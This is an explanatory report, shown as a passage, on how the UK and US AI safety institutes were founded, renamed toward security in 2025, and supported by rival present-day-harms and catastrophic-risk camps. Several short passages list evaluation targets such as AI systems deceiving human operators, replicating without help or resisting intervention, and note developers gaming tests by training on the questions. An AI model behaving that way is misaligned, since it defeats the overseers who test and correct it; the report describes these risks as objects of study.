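# The 2025 turn of the UK and US AI safety institutes toward security, and what it did to the coalition behind them

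## What were the AI safety institutes set up to do?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies the dangers they may pose. Britain and the United States launched the first two in early November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and took a third name in autumn 2026. In this report, "the UK institute" and "the US center" refer to the two bodies under any of their names.

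When the two governments renamed their institutes, they also changed their remits, the subjects the institutes were officially assigned to work on. People disagree about whether the change protected the institutes and whether it cost them supporters. Much of that disagreement depends on what each government had originally asked its institute to do, and the two governments had asked for different things.

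### Why governments wanted their own testers

Both bodies deal mainly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The same model can write software, answer a chemistry question and console a teenager. Its developers train it on a very large body of data, rather than programming each ability separately, and then find out what it can do.

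The institutes run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Testers might give a model a practice computer network to break into and record how far it gets. They might ask it about two job applicants who differ only in name and compare the answers. Or they might try to talk the model past its safeguards, as an attacker would, which is known as red-teaming. In pre-deployment testing, an outside body runs such evaluations before the developer releases the model. Testing before release matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, because downloaded copies can't be recalled. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the first job ministers gave the UK institute was to prepare to test the following year's models before launch,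 including open-source ones.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the institute, said that most tests of the most advanced AI systems took place inside the leading companies, to no common standard, and that outsiders had no way to verify the results. The press release said that developers should not be "marking their own homework".

Secrecy was another reason. To judge whether a model gives real help in building a weapon, a tester has to know what real help would look like, and governments guard that knowledge closely. Michelle Donelan, then the minister for science and technology, made this case to a House of Lords committee. She said in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023) that such tests "could have legal ramifications for private actors". She did not elaborate, but presumably a company that tests its own model for weapons knowledge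 may end up with material that is illegal to hold. She also argued that governments could not regulate AI well until they understood it better.

Neither institute had the power to compel companies to do anything. Donelan told the Lords that the UK institute was not a regulator, and its founding paper said it would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release one. Its tests depended on access to the companies' models. The companies had promised that access to the institute's predecessor, but the UK government wrote only that it would "seek" the same for the institute. A company that refused would, at worst, have broken a pledge. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other companies welcomed the institute at its launch, which is perhaps less surprising given how little power it had over them.

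### The UK institute's founding paper

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research team that ministers announced in April 2023, and kept the Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth. The government gave it three initial functions and the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI".

The first was to develop and run evaluations. The second was to do basic research on AI safety, such as techniques for finding bias in training data, ways to reduce the filter bubbles that personalised assistants may create, and work on why testers underestimate what a system can do. The third was to pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public, on a voluntary basis. As part of this, the government suggested creating a way for researchers and ordinary people to report harms from AI systems already in use.

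For the evaluations, the paper set four priorities:

- Dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that serve harmful ends as well as legitimate ones. Testers would measure how far a system helps someone commit cyber-crime, work with dangerous biology or chemistry, acquire weapons, persuade people, or run a large disinformation campaign.
- Societal impacts. The government expected the harms that AI was already causing to grow as more people used it, and wanted tests both before and after release.
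- System safety and security. Testers would attack the safeguards on AI systems, sometimes the whole system and sometimes a single component, to learn where they fail and how to mend them.
- Loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer effectively constrain what an AI system does. Testers would look for the ability to deceive human operators, to replicate without human help, or to adapt when people try to intervene. They might also track whether AI systems could help build more powerful ones.

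The UK government listed six subjects under societal impacts: psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation and persuasion, bias in systems' outputs and reasoning, damage to democracy and public trust in institutions, and systemic discrimination. Ministers promised in the launch publicity that the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

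The government wrote that early evaluations would "likely" cover the four areas, which was a statement of intent rather than a firm commitment. It planned the societal work differently from the rest, with part of it taking place after release and drawing on usage data and incident reports, because a laboratory test cannot show what happens when millions of people consult a chatbot. This work would also build on outside bodies, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The paper listed no such partners for the other three priorities. The government also wrote that the institute would concentrate on research that others in academia or industry could not or did not take forward. Together, these passages suggest that societal impacts had the weakest claim on the institute's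 own staff, although the government did not draw that conclusion in 2023.

The four headings also overlap. Persuasion and disinformation appear under dual-use capabilities, where the worry is a malicious person with a powerful tool, while manipulation and damage to democracy appear under societal impacts. A minister could therefore remove the societal heading without ending all work on persuasion, but bias appears under no other heading among the evaluation priorities.

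The government wrote that "both AI safety and security are in scope". It defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, to one person or to the world, including physical, psychological, social and economic harm. AI security meant protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft and leaks. On these definitions, a chatbot that helps someone make a nerve agent is a safety problem, while the theft of the chatbot's weights is a security problem. Neither definition matches the everyday sense of "security", protecting a country from its enemies, though the institute was to do work of that kind from the outset and to draw on defence and national security specialists for it.

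The scope also extended beyond general-purpose models to narrow AI, which is built for one specific task, if it had high potential for harm.

The government had put an initial £100 million into the Taskforce. It promised to fund the institute at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could keep showing that it needed that much. The institute also got priority access to a new £300 million network of public supercomputers.

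### The US center inside NIST

The United States placed its center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency. NIST has worked on measurement science and technical standards for more than 120 years and does not regulate AI companies. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, gave the department a long list of tasks, and the center was to help carry them out.

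In *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the U.S. Department of Commerce said that the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". It would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide environments where researchers could run tests.

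The US institute had much less money than its British counterpart. Congress provided "up to $10 million" for the 2024 fiscal year, which Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called a strong down payment in the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) reports that four senators had asked for the money to pay for extra staff, testing environments and joint research. Britain's £100 million was the Taskforce's starting investment, not a year's budget, and the US institute could also draw on the rest of NIST. The comparison is therefore loose, but the gap is still large.

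NIST partly addressed the shortage by forming a consortium of outside organisations. In the founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the agency invited companies, universities and non-profit groups to contribute expertise, data, models or facilities under a cooperative research agreement. About 200 joined at first, and the U.S. Department of Commerce counted roughly 280 a year after the executive order. The membership was mixed. NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives* includes statements from METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models for dangerous abilities, and from the Center for AI Safety. It also includes statements from BABL AI, which audits algorithms for bias and ethical risk, and Civic Hacker, whose founder wrote of building "anti-oppressive technologies". Joining committed an organisation to shared research on measurement, so the membership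 list is weak evidence of what any member thought the center was for.

The center later arranged access to unreleased models by consent, signing separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the center to receive the company's major new models before and after their public release. The center and each company would research how to evaluate the models' abilities and risks, and the center planned to work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

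The center received its most detailed instructions under Biden in October 2024, in a National Security Memorandum on AI (White House, 2024). The memorandum made the center the government's main point of contact with AI developers for testing frontier models. Testing would be voluntary and unclassified, and would cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", while the Department of Energy would handle nuclear risks. The center had 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release, a deadline that fell in April 2025, three months into the next presidency. Those tests had to assess whether a model could aid offensive hacking, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour on its own, or automate the building of other models that could do these things.

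A month after the memorandum, the center set up and chaired the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce, with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists subjects including nuclear, chemical and biological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The US center was therefore already doing national security work under a Democratic president, while it still had "safety" in its name.

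### Was bias ever part of the US center's remit?

It was, though never in the way that it was part of Britain's, and the American documents are not consistent about it.

The strongest evidence comes from the day the center was announced. In the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), officials said the center would write technical guidance for regulators on "identifying and mitigating against harmful algorithmic discrimination", as well as on authenticating human-made content, watermarking AI-generated content, transparency and privacy. The center would supply the methods, while other agencies would make and enforce any rules on discrimination. The Commerce Department's own announcement doesn't mention bias. Its closest phrase, about helping researchers "address known impacts", could mean bias or many other things.

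The consortium notice falls somewhere between the two. NIST listed "AI Fairness" and "Responsible AI" among the skills it wanted from members, but none of the nine tasks it set for the consortium mentions bias or discrimination. The closest is a task on "the complexities at the intersection of society and technology".

NIST set out most of its thinking about bias in the AI Risk Management Framework, which it published in January 2023, ten months before the center existed. The framework is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and it applies to a bank's lending software as much as to a frontier model. It lists managing harmful bias among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Officials tended to present the framework and the center as separate pieces of work. In testimony to a House committee for the Commerce Department in December 2023, Khan (2023) described the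 framework and a planned companion for generative AI, and then the center as a further initiative. In slides from June 2024, NIST (2024) likewise listed the generative AI companion among the agency's own deadlines under the executive order.

The separation was not complete. The White House had also said that the center would put the framework into practice, so one could argue that the center was responsible for everything in it, including bias. But the same sentence said the center would do this through guidelines and tools for evaluating and mitigating "dangerous capabilities", a phrase that doesn't fit discrimination well. In practice the center's leaders seem to have taken the narrower view. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* reported that the center's director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in an interview that it was specifically focused on advanced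 AI, especially frontier models. Much of the discrimination that American regulators deal with comes from simpler software, such as programs that screen tenants or job applicants.

The National Security Memorandum eventually added bias to the center's testing remit. In it, the White House also wanted the voluntary tests to cover threats to people's rights and liberties "as appropriate", and its examples included discrimination, bias, privacy and freedom of expression. The instruction on weapons and hacking, a few paragraphs later, has a deadline, a minimum number of models and a list of abilities that the tests "shall" assess. The clause on rights has none of these, so the center could have complied with a large programme or with almost nothing.

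The two governments therefore had different things to cut when they turned to security in 2025. British ministers had included bias and discrimination in the UK institute's evaluation priorities, so dropping them meant changing the institute's purpose. In the United States, most of NIST's guidance on bias was in the framework, so a new administration could rewrite the center's mission without removing that guidance, or cut back the framework with little effect on the center's testing.

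## Why did people who disagree about AI's dangers both support the institutes?

The two camps that supported the institutes had been arguing with each other for years, so they may not have been a coalition that the renamings could split. The present-day-harms camp consists of researchers and groups concerned first with harm that AI already does, such as discrimination, misinformation and surveillance. The catastrophic-risk camp worries first about mass-casualty misuse and loss of control. Both camps wanted someone other than the companies to test AI, and in the United States some of their best-known organisations signed the same request to Congress in 2024. They acted together much less in Britain.

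### The two camps

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the catastrophic-risk camp to two writers, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argued that AI far more capable than people could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, so researchers should learn to align it with human aims before anyone builds it. Yudkowsky thinks any superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and lead to human extinction. Later researchers turned these worries into technical problems, such as how people can supervise a system whose work they can't check. The camp includes Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and, in Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

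The present-day-harms camp grew out of social science and applied ethics. Suppose a bank's software turns down too many black applicants. An engineer might conclude that someone gave the software the wrong goal. Researchers in this camp are more likely to say that the bank has automated an old pattern of discrimination, and to ask who chose the goal. They tend to want regulation and a say for the people affected, as well as better software. American members include the AI Now Institute, Data & Society and the Algorithmic Justice League, along with older civil liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). British members include the Ada Lovelace Institute, trade unions and digital rights campaigners.

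People worried about AI's dangers don't all want the same thing. Amba Kak, who runs AI Now, used her speech at the Bletchley summit to warn against "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors" (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*). A government laboratory could test models for bias thoroughly and do nothing about that dominance.

Members of the present-day-harms camp say that talk of extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people AI is already hurting. Engineers in the other camp reply that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller call these the distraction argument and the scoping argument, and think they help explain why the camps rarely work together. In their analysis of 6,442 papers from twelve AI conferences, 83.1% of co-author links joined two people in the same category. This is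 a rough measure, because they sorted authors by counting keywords, and about half of the authors in the network had used terms from both lists.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined how researchers in each field write about the other. It used a language model to score about 3,500 papers and classed 95.4% as "disengaged". A paper got the lowest engagement score if it never mentioned the other field, so the figure mostly reflects researchers writing about their own subject. Only 32 papers were openly confrontational, a style more common on the ethics side. This suggests that the two camps had little contact rather than open hostility, at least in their research.

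### What both wanted from a government tester

People who disagree about AI's dangers can still want the same public body. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021), published before either institute existed, suggested how people with near-term and long-term worries could cooperate on particular AI policies while keeping their differences. It borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a course of action without agreeing on the reasons for it.

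Both camps had reason to support a testing institute. Their researchers depended on the companies for access to the most advanced models, whether they wanted to test for racial bias or for the ability to help someone make a bioweapon. Neither camp trusted the companies to report on themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), a statement from the Bletchley summit by a group drawn mostly from the present-day-harms camp, said that companies "cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework". British ministers used nearly the same phrase that week.

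The two camps also thought that governments knew too little about AI. The catastrophic-risk camp believed governments mainly lacked technical knowledge, some of it secret. The present-day-harms camp wanted officials who could study AI along with the people and organisations that use it, an approach its researchers call sociotechnical. The UK government promised both kinds of knowledge in its founding paper for the institute, writing that governments had to develop "sophisticated technical and sociotechnical expertise" of their own.

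Twenty-one American groups made a more ambitious argument in a March 2024 letter to the commerce secretary, *Ensuring “AI safety” into the future* (2024), which the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) helped organise. They argued that work on today's harms would itself prepare governments for later ones, and called methods for finding, measuring and preventing harm "evergreen". Testing a system before release, assessing its impact and measuring it again in use would help against discrimination now and, they thought, against an AI system that hijacks a power grid later.

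This is persuasive for general testing habits, but less so for the tests themselves. A tester checking whether a model can explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen mainly needs the model and a biologist. Testing whether a hiring tool discriminates requires knowing who uses the tool, on which applicants, and what the employer does with the score. A laboratory that tests models before release is well placed to do the first but not the second. The catastrophic-risk camp therefore stood to gain more from the institutes as the governments built them, even where the remit listed everyone's concerns.

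Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for arrangements in which each side pursues its own agenda within a shared framework. They think this can hold a broad coalition together without resolving the deeper disagreement. They also warn that one side may invoke the other's concerns as cover without changing its own priorities. A critic could have accused the UK institute of doing this with its societal impacts heading from the start.

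### The word “safety”

Agreement was easier to reach because politicians could use "AI safety" without saying which camp's meaning they had in mind. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophy paper, notes that people often define the field as dealing mainly or only with catastrophic harm from future systems. But the White House had already used a wider meaning in its 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which treated discrimination and bias as matters of safety, as Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety*. Vice President Kamala Harris also took the wider view around the time of the Bletchley summit, when she said that governments had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk".

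Brian Chen, policy director of Data & Society, quoted that speech two weeks later and advised his own side to be wary of it. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023), he granted that uniting the "competing camps" under one phrase was smart politics. But he thought it would leave activists with audits, standards and reporting requirements, and no way to challenge the surveillance and weak labour protections that make AI profitable. He compared it to the Truman administration's promise of a "right to safety" for black Americans, which he said produced more modern policing and, eventually, more prisons.

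Yudkowsky disliked the shared word for the opposite reason. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024), he said that preventing extinction and making banks' AI lend fairly were different projects and should have different names. He guessed that people who work on bias were broadening every term for anti-extinction work to kill that work. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked more mildly that people name the danger they mean, such as deepfakes.

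Albergotti also reported a concern in March 2024, almost a year before either government renamed its institute. Someone who had attended a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee worried that if "safety" covered both bioweapons and content moderation, conservatives might come to treat the whole subject as "woke AI". The breadth that let both camps support an institute could also give politicians a reason to attack it.

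### Britain

British civil society groups were unhappy with the Bletchley summit before it began. On 30 October 2023 more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners sent the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, an open letter calling the event "a missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI. The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and union confederations that represent tens of millions of workers.

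In the full text, which the TUC published, the signatories described the summit as "overly focused on speculation about the remote ‘existential risks’ of ‘frontier’ AI systems". Their own examples were people fired by an algorithm or profiled by a lender based on their postcode. They objected equally to the guest list, because the companies that built the frontier systems were there to help shape the rules. In a press release for the letter, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), the Connected by Data campaigner Adam Cantwell-Corn called this the "unacceptable domination of AI policy by narrow interests".

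Damini Satija, who led Amnesty International's work on algorithmic accountability, made a more pointed complaint in *Global UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023). Sunak had promoted AI tools for catching benefit fraud the week before. On her account, the government was warning the world about AI while using it on some of its poorest citizens.

The open letter was about the summit, and its signatories wrote it before ministers launched the institute, so it doesn't show what they thought of the institute. The post-summit communiqué comes closer, because its twelve signatories had attended the summit and set out priorities for any national or international institutes that might follow. They wanted testers to examine AI where people use it, and research free of industry influence. They said regulators and researchers should set the terms of access for independent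 evaluators, and governments should regulate well-documented harms without waiting for more research.

Most of the twelve signatories were from the present-day-harms camp, among them AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League and the researcher Deborah Raji. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on extreme risks, also signed. The communiqué, which set conditions, was the closest the two camps came to acting together around the British launch.

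Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's work on the AI Bill of Rights, had objected even earlier, in July 2023, when the UK institute was still a taskforce. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, they argued that the technical agenda then dominant in AI safety could not answer the critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit AI's "current and potential dangers". They thought the technical agenda would fail on future dangers as well as present ones, because both would depend on who controls AI and what they use it for. They were therefore asking for more than a share of the money for present-day problems.

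The founding paper that November addressed some of this criticism by including a heading on societal impacts, but the institute's first partners suggest a different emphasis. *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (techUK, 2024) lists nine. Three of them, ARC Evals, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research, came from the catastrophic-risk camp, and several others were security or biosecurity specialists. The Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in AI, was the closest to the present-day-harms camp. Partners supply skills, so the list is only a rough guide to the institute's priorities.

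The most detailed British critique came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which the government had named as a source for the societal work. Its *Safety first?*, published on 17 May 2024, six months after the launch, drew on conversations with dozens of people who worked on AI evaluation or on safety in other industries. The paper gave three reasons for concluding that testing models could not show whether the products built on them were safe.

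- Developers can game the tests, for instance by training a model on the questions. The available tests were also especially poor at measuring effects on minority communities.
- A small change to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably or undo its safeguards. A company might therefore give the institute one version and sell the public another, which the researchers called "bait-and-switch".
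- Safety depends on how people use a system and how it changes what they do. Drug regulators can predict fairly well how patients will take a medicine. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose model, so a test of GPT-4 says little about an app built on it.

The researchers were just as worried about the institute's lack of power. They cited press reports that three of the four major developers had not given the institute the early access it had asked for. When it did get access, it could usually prompt a model but could not inspect the training data. The researchers wanted Parliament to let the institute and other regulators demand access to models, data and documents, and block the release of anything too dangerous. They also wanted the institute to work with the regulators of particular industries, on ordinary AI systems as well as frontier ones. They noted that established safety regulators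 typically cost more than £100 million a year.

Little of this is specific to people concerned with present-day harms. Someone who feared a runaway model would also want the power to stop its release. The two camps disagree about the first step, because a worrying laboratory result is useful on its own if the danger is a model's knowledge of pathogens, but much less useful if the danger is a benefits office that trusts its software too much. The Ada Lovelace Institute did want the UK institute to exist, with a wider remit and legal backing.

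The British camp mostly did not support the institute, and its main supporter, the Ada Lovelace Institute, did so conditionally. Unions and human rights groups had focused on regulation and the summit's guest list, and had never adopted the institute as their own. This is odd given the institutes' remits, since bias had a firmer place in Britain's. But Nelson told Albergotti that the UK institute had narrowed safety to technical questions about future systems, while the American approach, judging by Harris's speech, was broad. Critics seem to have judged each institute less by its founding paper than by the politicians and events around it, which for the UK institute meant the Bletchley summit.

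### The United States

Many American groups had a reason to welcome the US center that British groups lacked, because it was part of NIST, an agency they trusted and one that had already written guidance on AI bias. In the March 2024 letter, the 21 groups praised NIST's record and said that some of them had joined the center's consortium. The signatories included the ACLU, AI Now, Consumer Reports, Mozilla, Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO's technology institute. One of the letter's two contacts was Chen, who had told people four months earlier to resist the "safety" banner and was now helping to ask for a broad definition of it.

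The groups attached conditions to their support. They accepted that novel risks deserved "some attention", but did not want this to take attention away from existing harms. They wanted the center to cover "more prosaic automated decision systems" as well as the most advanced models. They called the evidence for existential risk speculative, and in a footnote they quoted a complaint from the House science committee that research on it was "often self-referential". NIST was facing budget cuts, so the groups had reason to fear that it would neglect its existing work to fund the new work.

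A month later, the two camps jointly asked Congress for money. In a letter that the Federation of American Scientists (2024) announced on 23 April, more than 80 organisations urged Congress to meet NIST's $48 million request for AI-related work, including the center. The five organisers included the Center for AI Safety, from one camp, and Public Knowledge, a consumer and internet policy group closer to the other. By a rough count, ten groups from each camp signed. The ACLU and the Leadership Conference's civil rights and technology center signed alongside the Future of Life Institute and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This is the clearest case of a cross-camp coalition in either country, and it fits Stix and Maas's description because the signatories did not need to agree on which dangers NIST should study first.

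It was still a request to fund NIST, so a group that cared only about the agency's work on bias could readily sign it. Public Knowledge's *NIST Funding Letter on AI Safety* did describe the money as part of the center's work. But only seven of the 21 groups from March signed in April, and Data & Society and AI Now did not.

The October 2024 letter is a better test, because it was about the center itself. The center existed only because the Commerce Department had created it, and the signatories asked Congress to write it into law before the end of the year. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit advocacy group, led the effort. ARI spoke of "over 60" supporters in its announcement, *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*. The letter (ITI and ARI, 2024) has 66 signatories, including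 the two organisers.

| Kind of signatory | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, investors and trade bodies | 45 | Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Palantir, ITI |
| Catastrophic-risk groups | 5 | AI Policy Institute, Center for AI Policy, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, FAR AI, Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| Present-day-harms groups | 2 | Public Knowledge, Thorn |
| Others | 14 | ARI, Carnegie Mellon University, Encode Justice, Federation of American Scientists |

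Some of these placements are debatable. Encode Justice, a youth organisation, has campaigned on both kinds of harm, and ARI also works on both. Moving them would raise the present-day-harms count to four, but this would matter little because businesses and their associations made up about two thirds of the list. Thorn fights child sexual abuse, and Public Knowledge is best known for internet and consumer policy, so neither is mainly a civil rights group. None of the 21 groups from March signed.

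The text suits the companies that signed it. ITI and ARI appealed to Congress on the grounds of innovation, competitiveness, national security and the risk that other countries would "write the rules". They didn't mention bias, civil rights or loss of control. The catastrophic-risk groups could accept the silence on loss of control because they were getting what they wanted, a permanent body that would test models before release.

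The civil rights groups may have stayed away partly because of the bills themselves. The letter endorsed the efforts behind two of them, including the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act. When a Senate committee approved that bill in the summer, it accepted an amendment from the Republican senator Ted Cruz. According to Transformer's *Senate Commerce Committee advances*, the amendment required the president to forbid federal agencies from saying that AI should be "designed in an equitable way" or that developers should carry out equity assessments. An organisation that fights discrimination would have had trouble praising that bill. But most of the same groups had also been missing when companies endorsed it earlier that week, before the committee voted, so the amendment can't be the whole explanation. The organisers may not have approached them, or the groups may have cared about NIST's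 wider work on AI but not much about the center.

Support from the American present-day-harms camp was therefore conditional. Some of its leading members would lobby for NIST's budget and sit in the center's consortium as long as the agency kept working on existing harms, but very few would work to make the center permanent. The catastrophic-risk camp's support was firmer. *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, published by the Center for AI Policy, one of that camp's lobby groups, warned that without a law, the NIST center's "scope could shift or even be eliminated through simple department-level action".

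## What changed in Britain in February 2025, and why?

Britain's institute also had no law of its own protecting its scope. Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in July 2024, used a speech at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 to replace "safety" with "security" in the institute's name and remove bias and discrimination from its remit.

Kyle kept almost everything else, including work on loss of control. He said the public expected the change and that it only described what the institute already did. Several journalists thought he was following Washington. Each explanation fits some of the evidence, but no published document shows which is right.

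### What ministers added, kept and dropped

Kyle and his Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out the change in the speech, a press release the same day, and a letter and a written statement to Parliament on 24 February.

The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the team would study a range of crimes, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that reports of such images had quadrupled in a year and described thieves who stole $25 million by using live deepfakes to pose as bank officials on a video call. The founding paper had mentioned cyber-crime, but neither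 fraud nor child abuse. MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) therefore had reason, at least on crime, to describe the institute's role as "broadened".

The department also announced closer links with defence and intelligence bodies: the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. It is hard to tell how much of this was new, since the 2023 plan had already called for specialists from these fields. The department wrote in its press release that the institute "will" partner with the defence laboratory, but ten days later Kyle told Parliament in his letter that the two already worked together closely.

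Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers publish the weights. Britain would share the results with allies but not with the public. Early in the speech, he had mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as the latest example of how suddenly AI can advance.

Loss of control stayed in the institute's remit, although the risks listed in the press release all involve people misusing AI. A few hours before Kyle's Munich speech, Meyer (2025) concluded in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok". In the speech, however, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how it could happen. He returned to the subject in the letter and the written statement,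 citing a warning in the *International AI Safety Report* that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. The first grant fund under the new name, which the government announced in *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, offered researchers up to £200,000 each for work that included keeping AI systems under human oversight and control.

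Kyle ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. Excluding freedom of speech was strange, because it had never been among the institute's evaluation priorities. The nearest subjects in the founding paper were disinformation, manipulation and public trust in institutions.

| Subject | 2023 founding paper | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks | Included | Kept, and put first |
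| Weaknesses in models' safeguards | Included | Kept |
| Loss of control | Included | Kept, though missing from the press release |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse images | Not mentioned | Added |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Dropped |
| Freedom of speech | Not mentioned | Ruled out |
| Damage to democracy | Included | Mentioned only as an aim of hostile users |
| Privacy, psychological effects, manipulation | Included | Not mentioned |

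Ministers had neither dropped the subjects in the last row nor said that work on them would continue, so the institute's managers had some freedom to decide.

The word "security" also changed meaning. The founding paper had used it for protecting AI systems, but Kyle used it for protecting the country and its citizens. The department described the institute's subject as "serious AI risks with security implications", a phrase that could cover a great deal. An AI system that escapes human control has security implications, and so might one that gives millions of people false information about an election. The new name did not by itself exclude much, which is perhaps why ministers stated the exclusions separately.

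### Whether the remit had really changed

The department wrote in the press release that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A few paragraphs later, it quoted Kyle as saying "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change". The Press Association contrasted the two statements in one sentence of its report, which LBC published as *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* (2025).

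Both statements could be true if the institute had done little or no work on bias, and that became the official position. Kyle (2025) said in the written statement *AI Security Institute* that the new name better reflected the team's "essential remit, and the priorities they have always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, still the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security "from the start". Kyle gave the same explanation in an ITN report by Brooksl, saying he wanted "to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". He said he had watched the institute at work for six or seven months, and mentioned its research on chemical, biological and radiological dangers.

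This is wrong about the remit. The founding paper included bias in the institute's evaluation priorities. In the same paper, the UK government explained why AI safety needed more than technical expertise, and gave "evaluating bias in AI systems" as one of two examples of a measure to improve safety. Ministers also wrote that the list of priorities was likely to expand as the institute grew.

The claim that societal impacts fell outside the institute's "essential remit" is closer to the truth as an account of its work, but still overstated. The AI Safety Institute announced in its third progress report that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, was joining as research director to lead its societal impacts work. In February 2024, techUK (2024), the technology industry's trade association, listed societal impacts among the four areas that the institute's pre-deployment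 testing would cover. Meyer pointed out that the institute had also invited grant applications on societal subjects. A senior appointment and an offer of research grants are more than one would expect for a subject outside the essential remit.

Kyle's wording also softened over the ten days. In Munich he said of the scientists, "They are not looking into freedom of speech", and added that they were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". In the written statement he said only that their work "doesn't centre on" these things, which would still allow a modest programme of bias tests.

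The 2023 government had asked the institute to measure bias, which requires "deciding what counts as bias," though Kyle's critics could fairly say that nobody had asked it to define the word. A tester who compares a model's answers about two job applicants, for example, has to choose which differences are unfair. People disagree about that choice for political reasons, and Kyle thought scientists should not make it: "They are not politicians – nor should they be." This is a real argument for leaving bias to someone else, but it doesn't support the claim that the institute's priorities had always been the same.

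Kyle most likely changed the remit substantially but most of the staff's daily work very little. The founding paper had already suggested that societal impacts were the lowest priority for the staff's time. The announcement doesn't show how much of the societal work then stopped.

### What the public expected

Kyle told his Munich audience that the institute would now match "what most people would expect" of such a body. In his letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) described this as "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", but he cited no poll in the speech or the letter.

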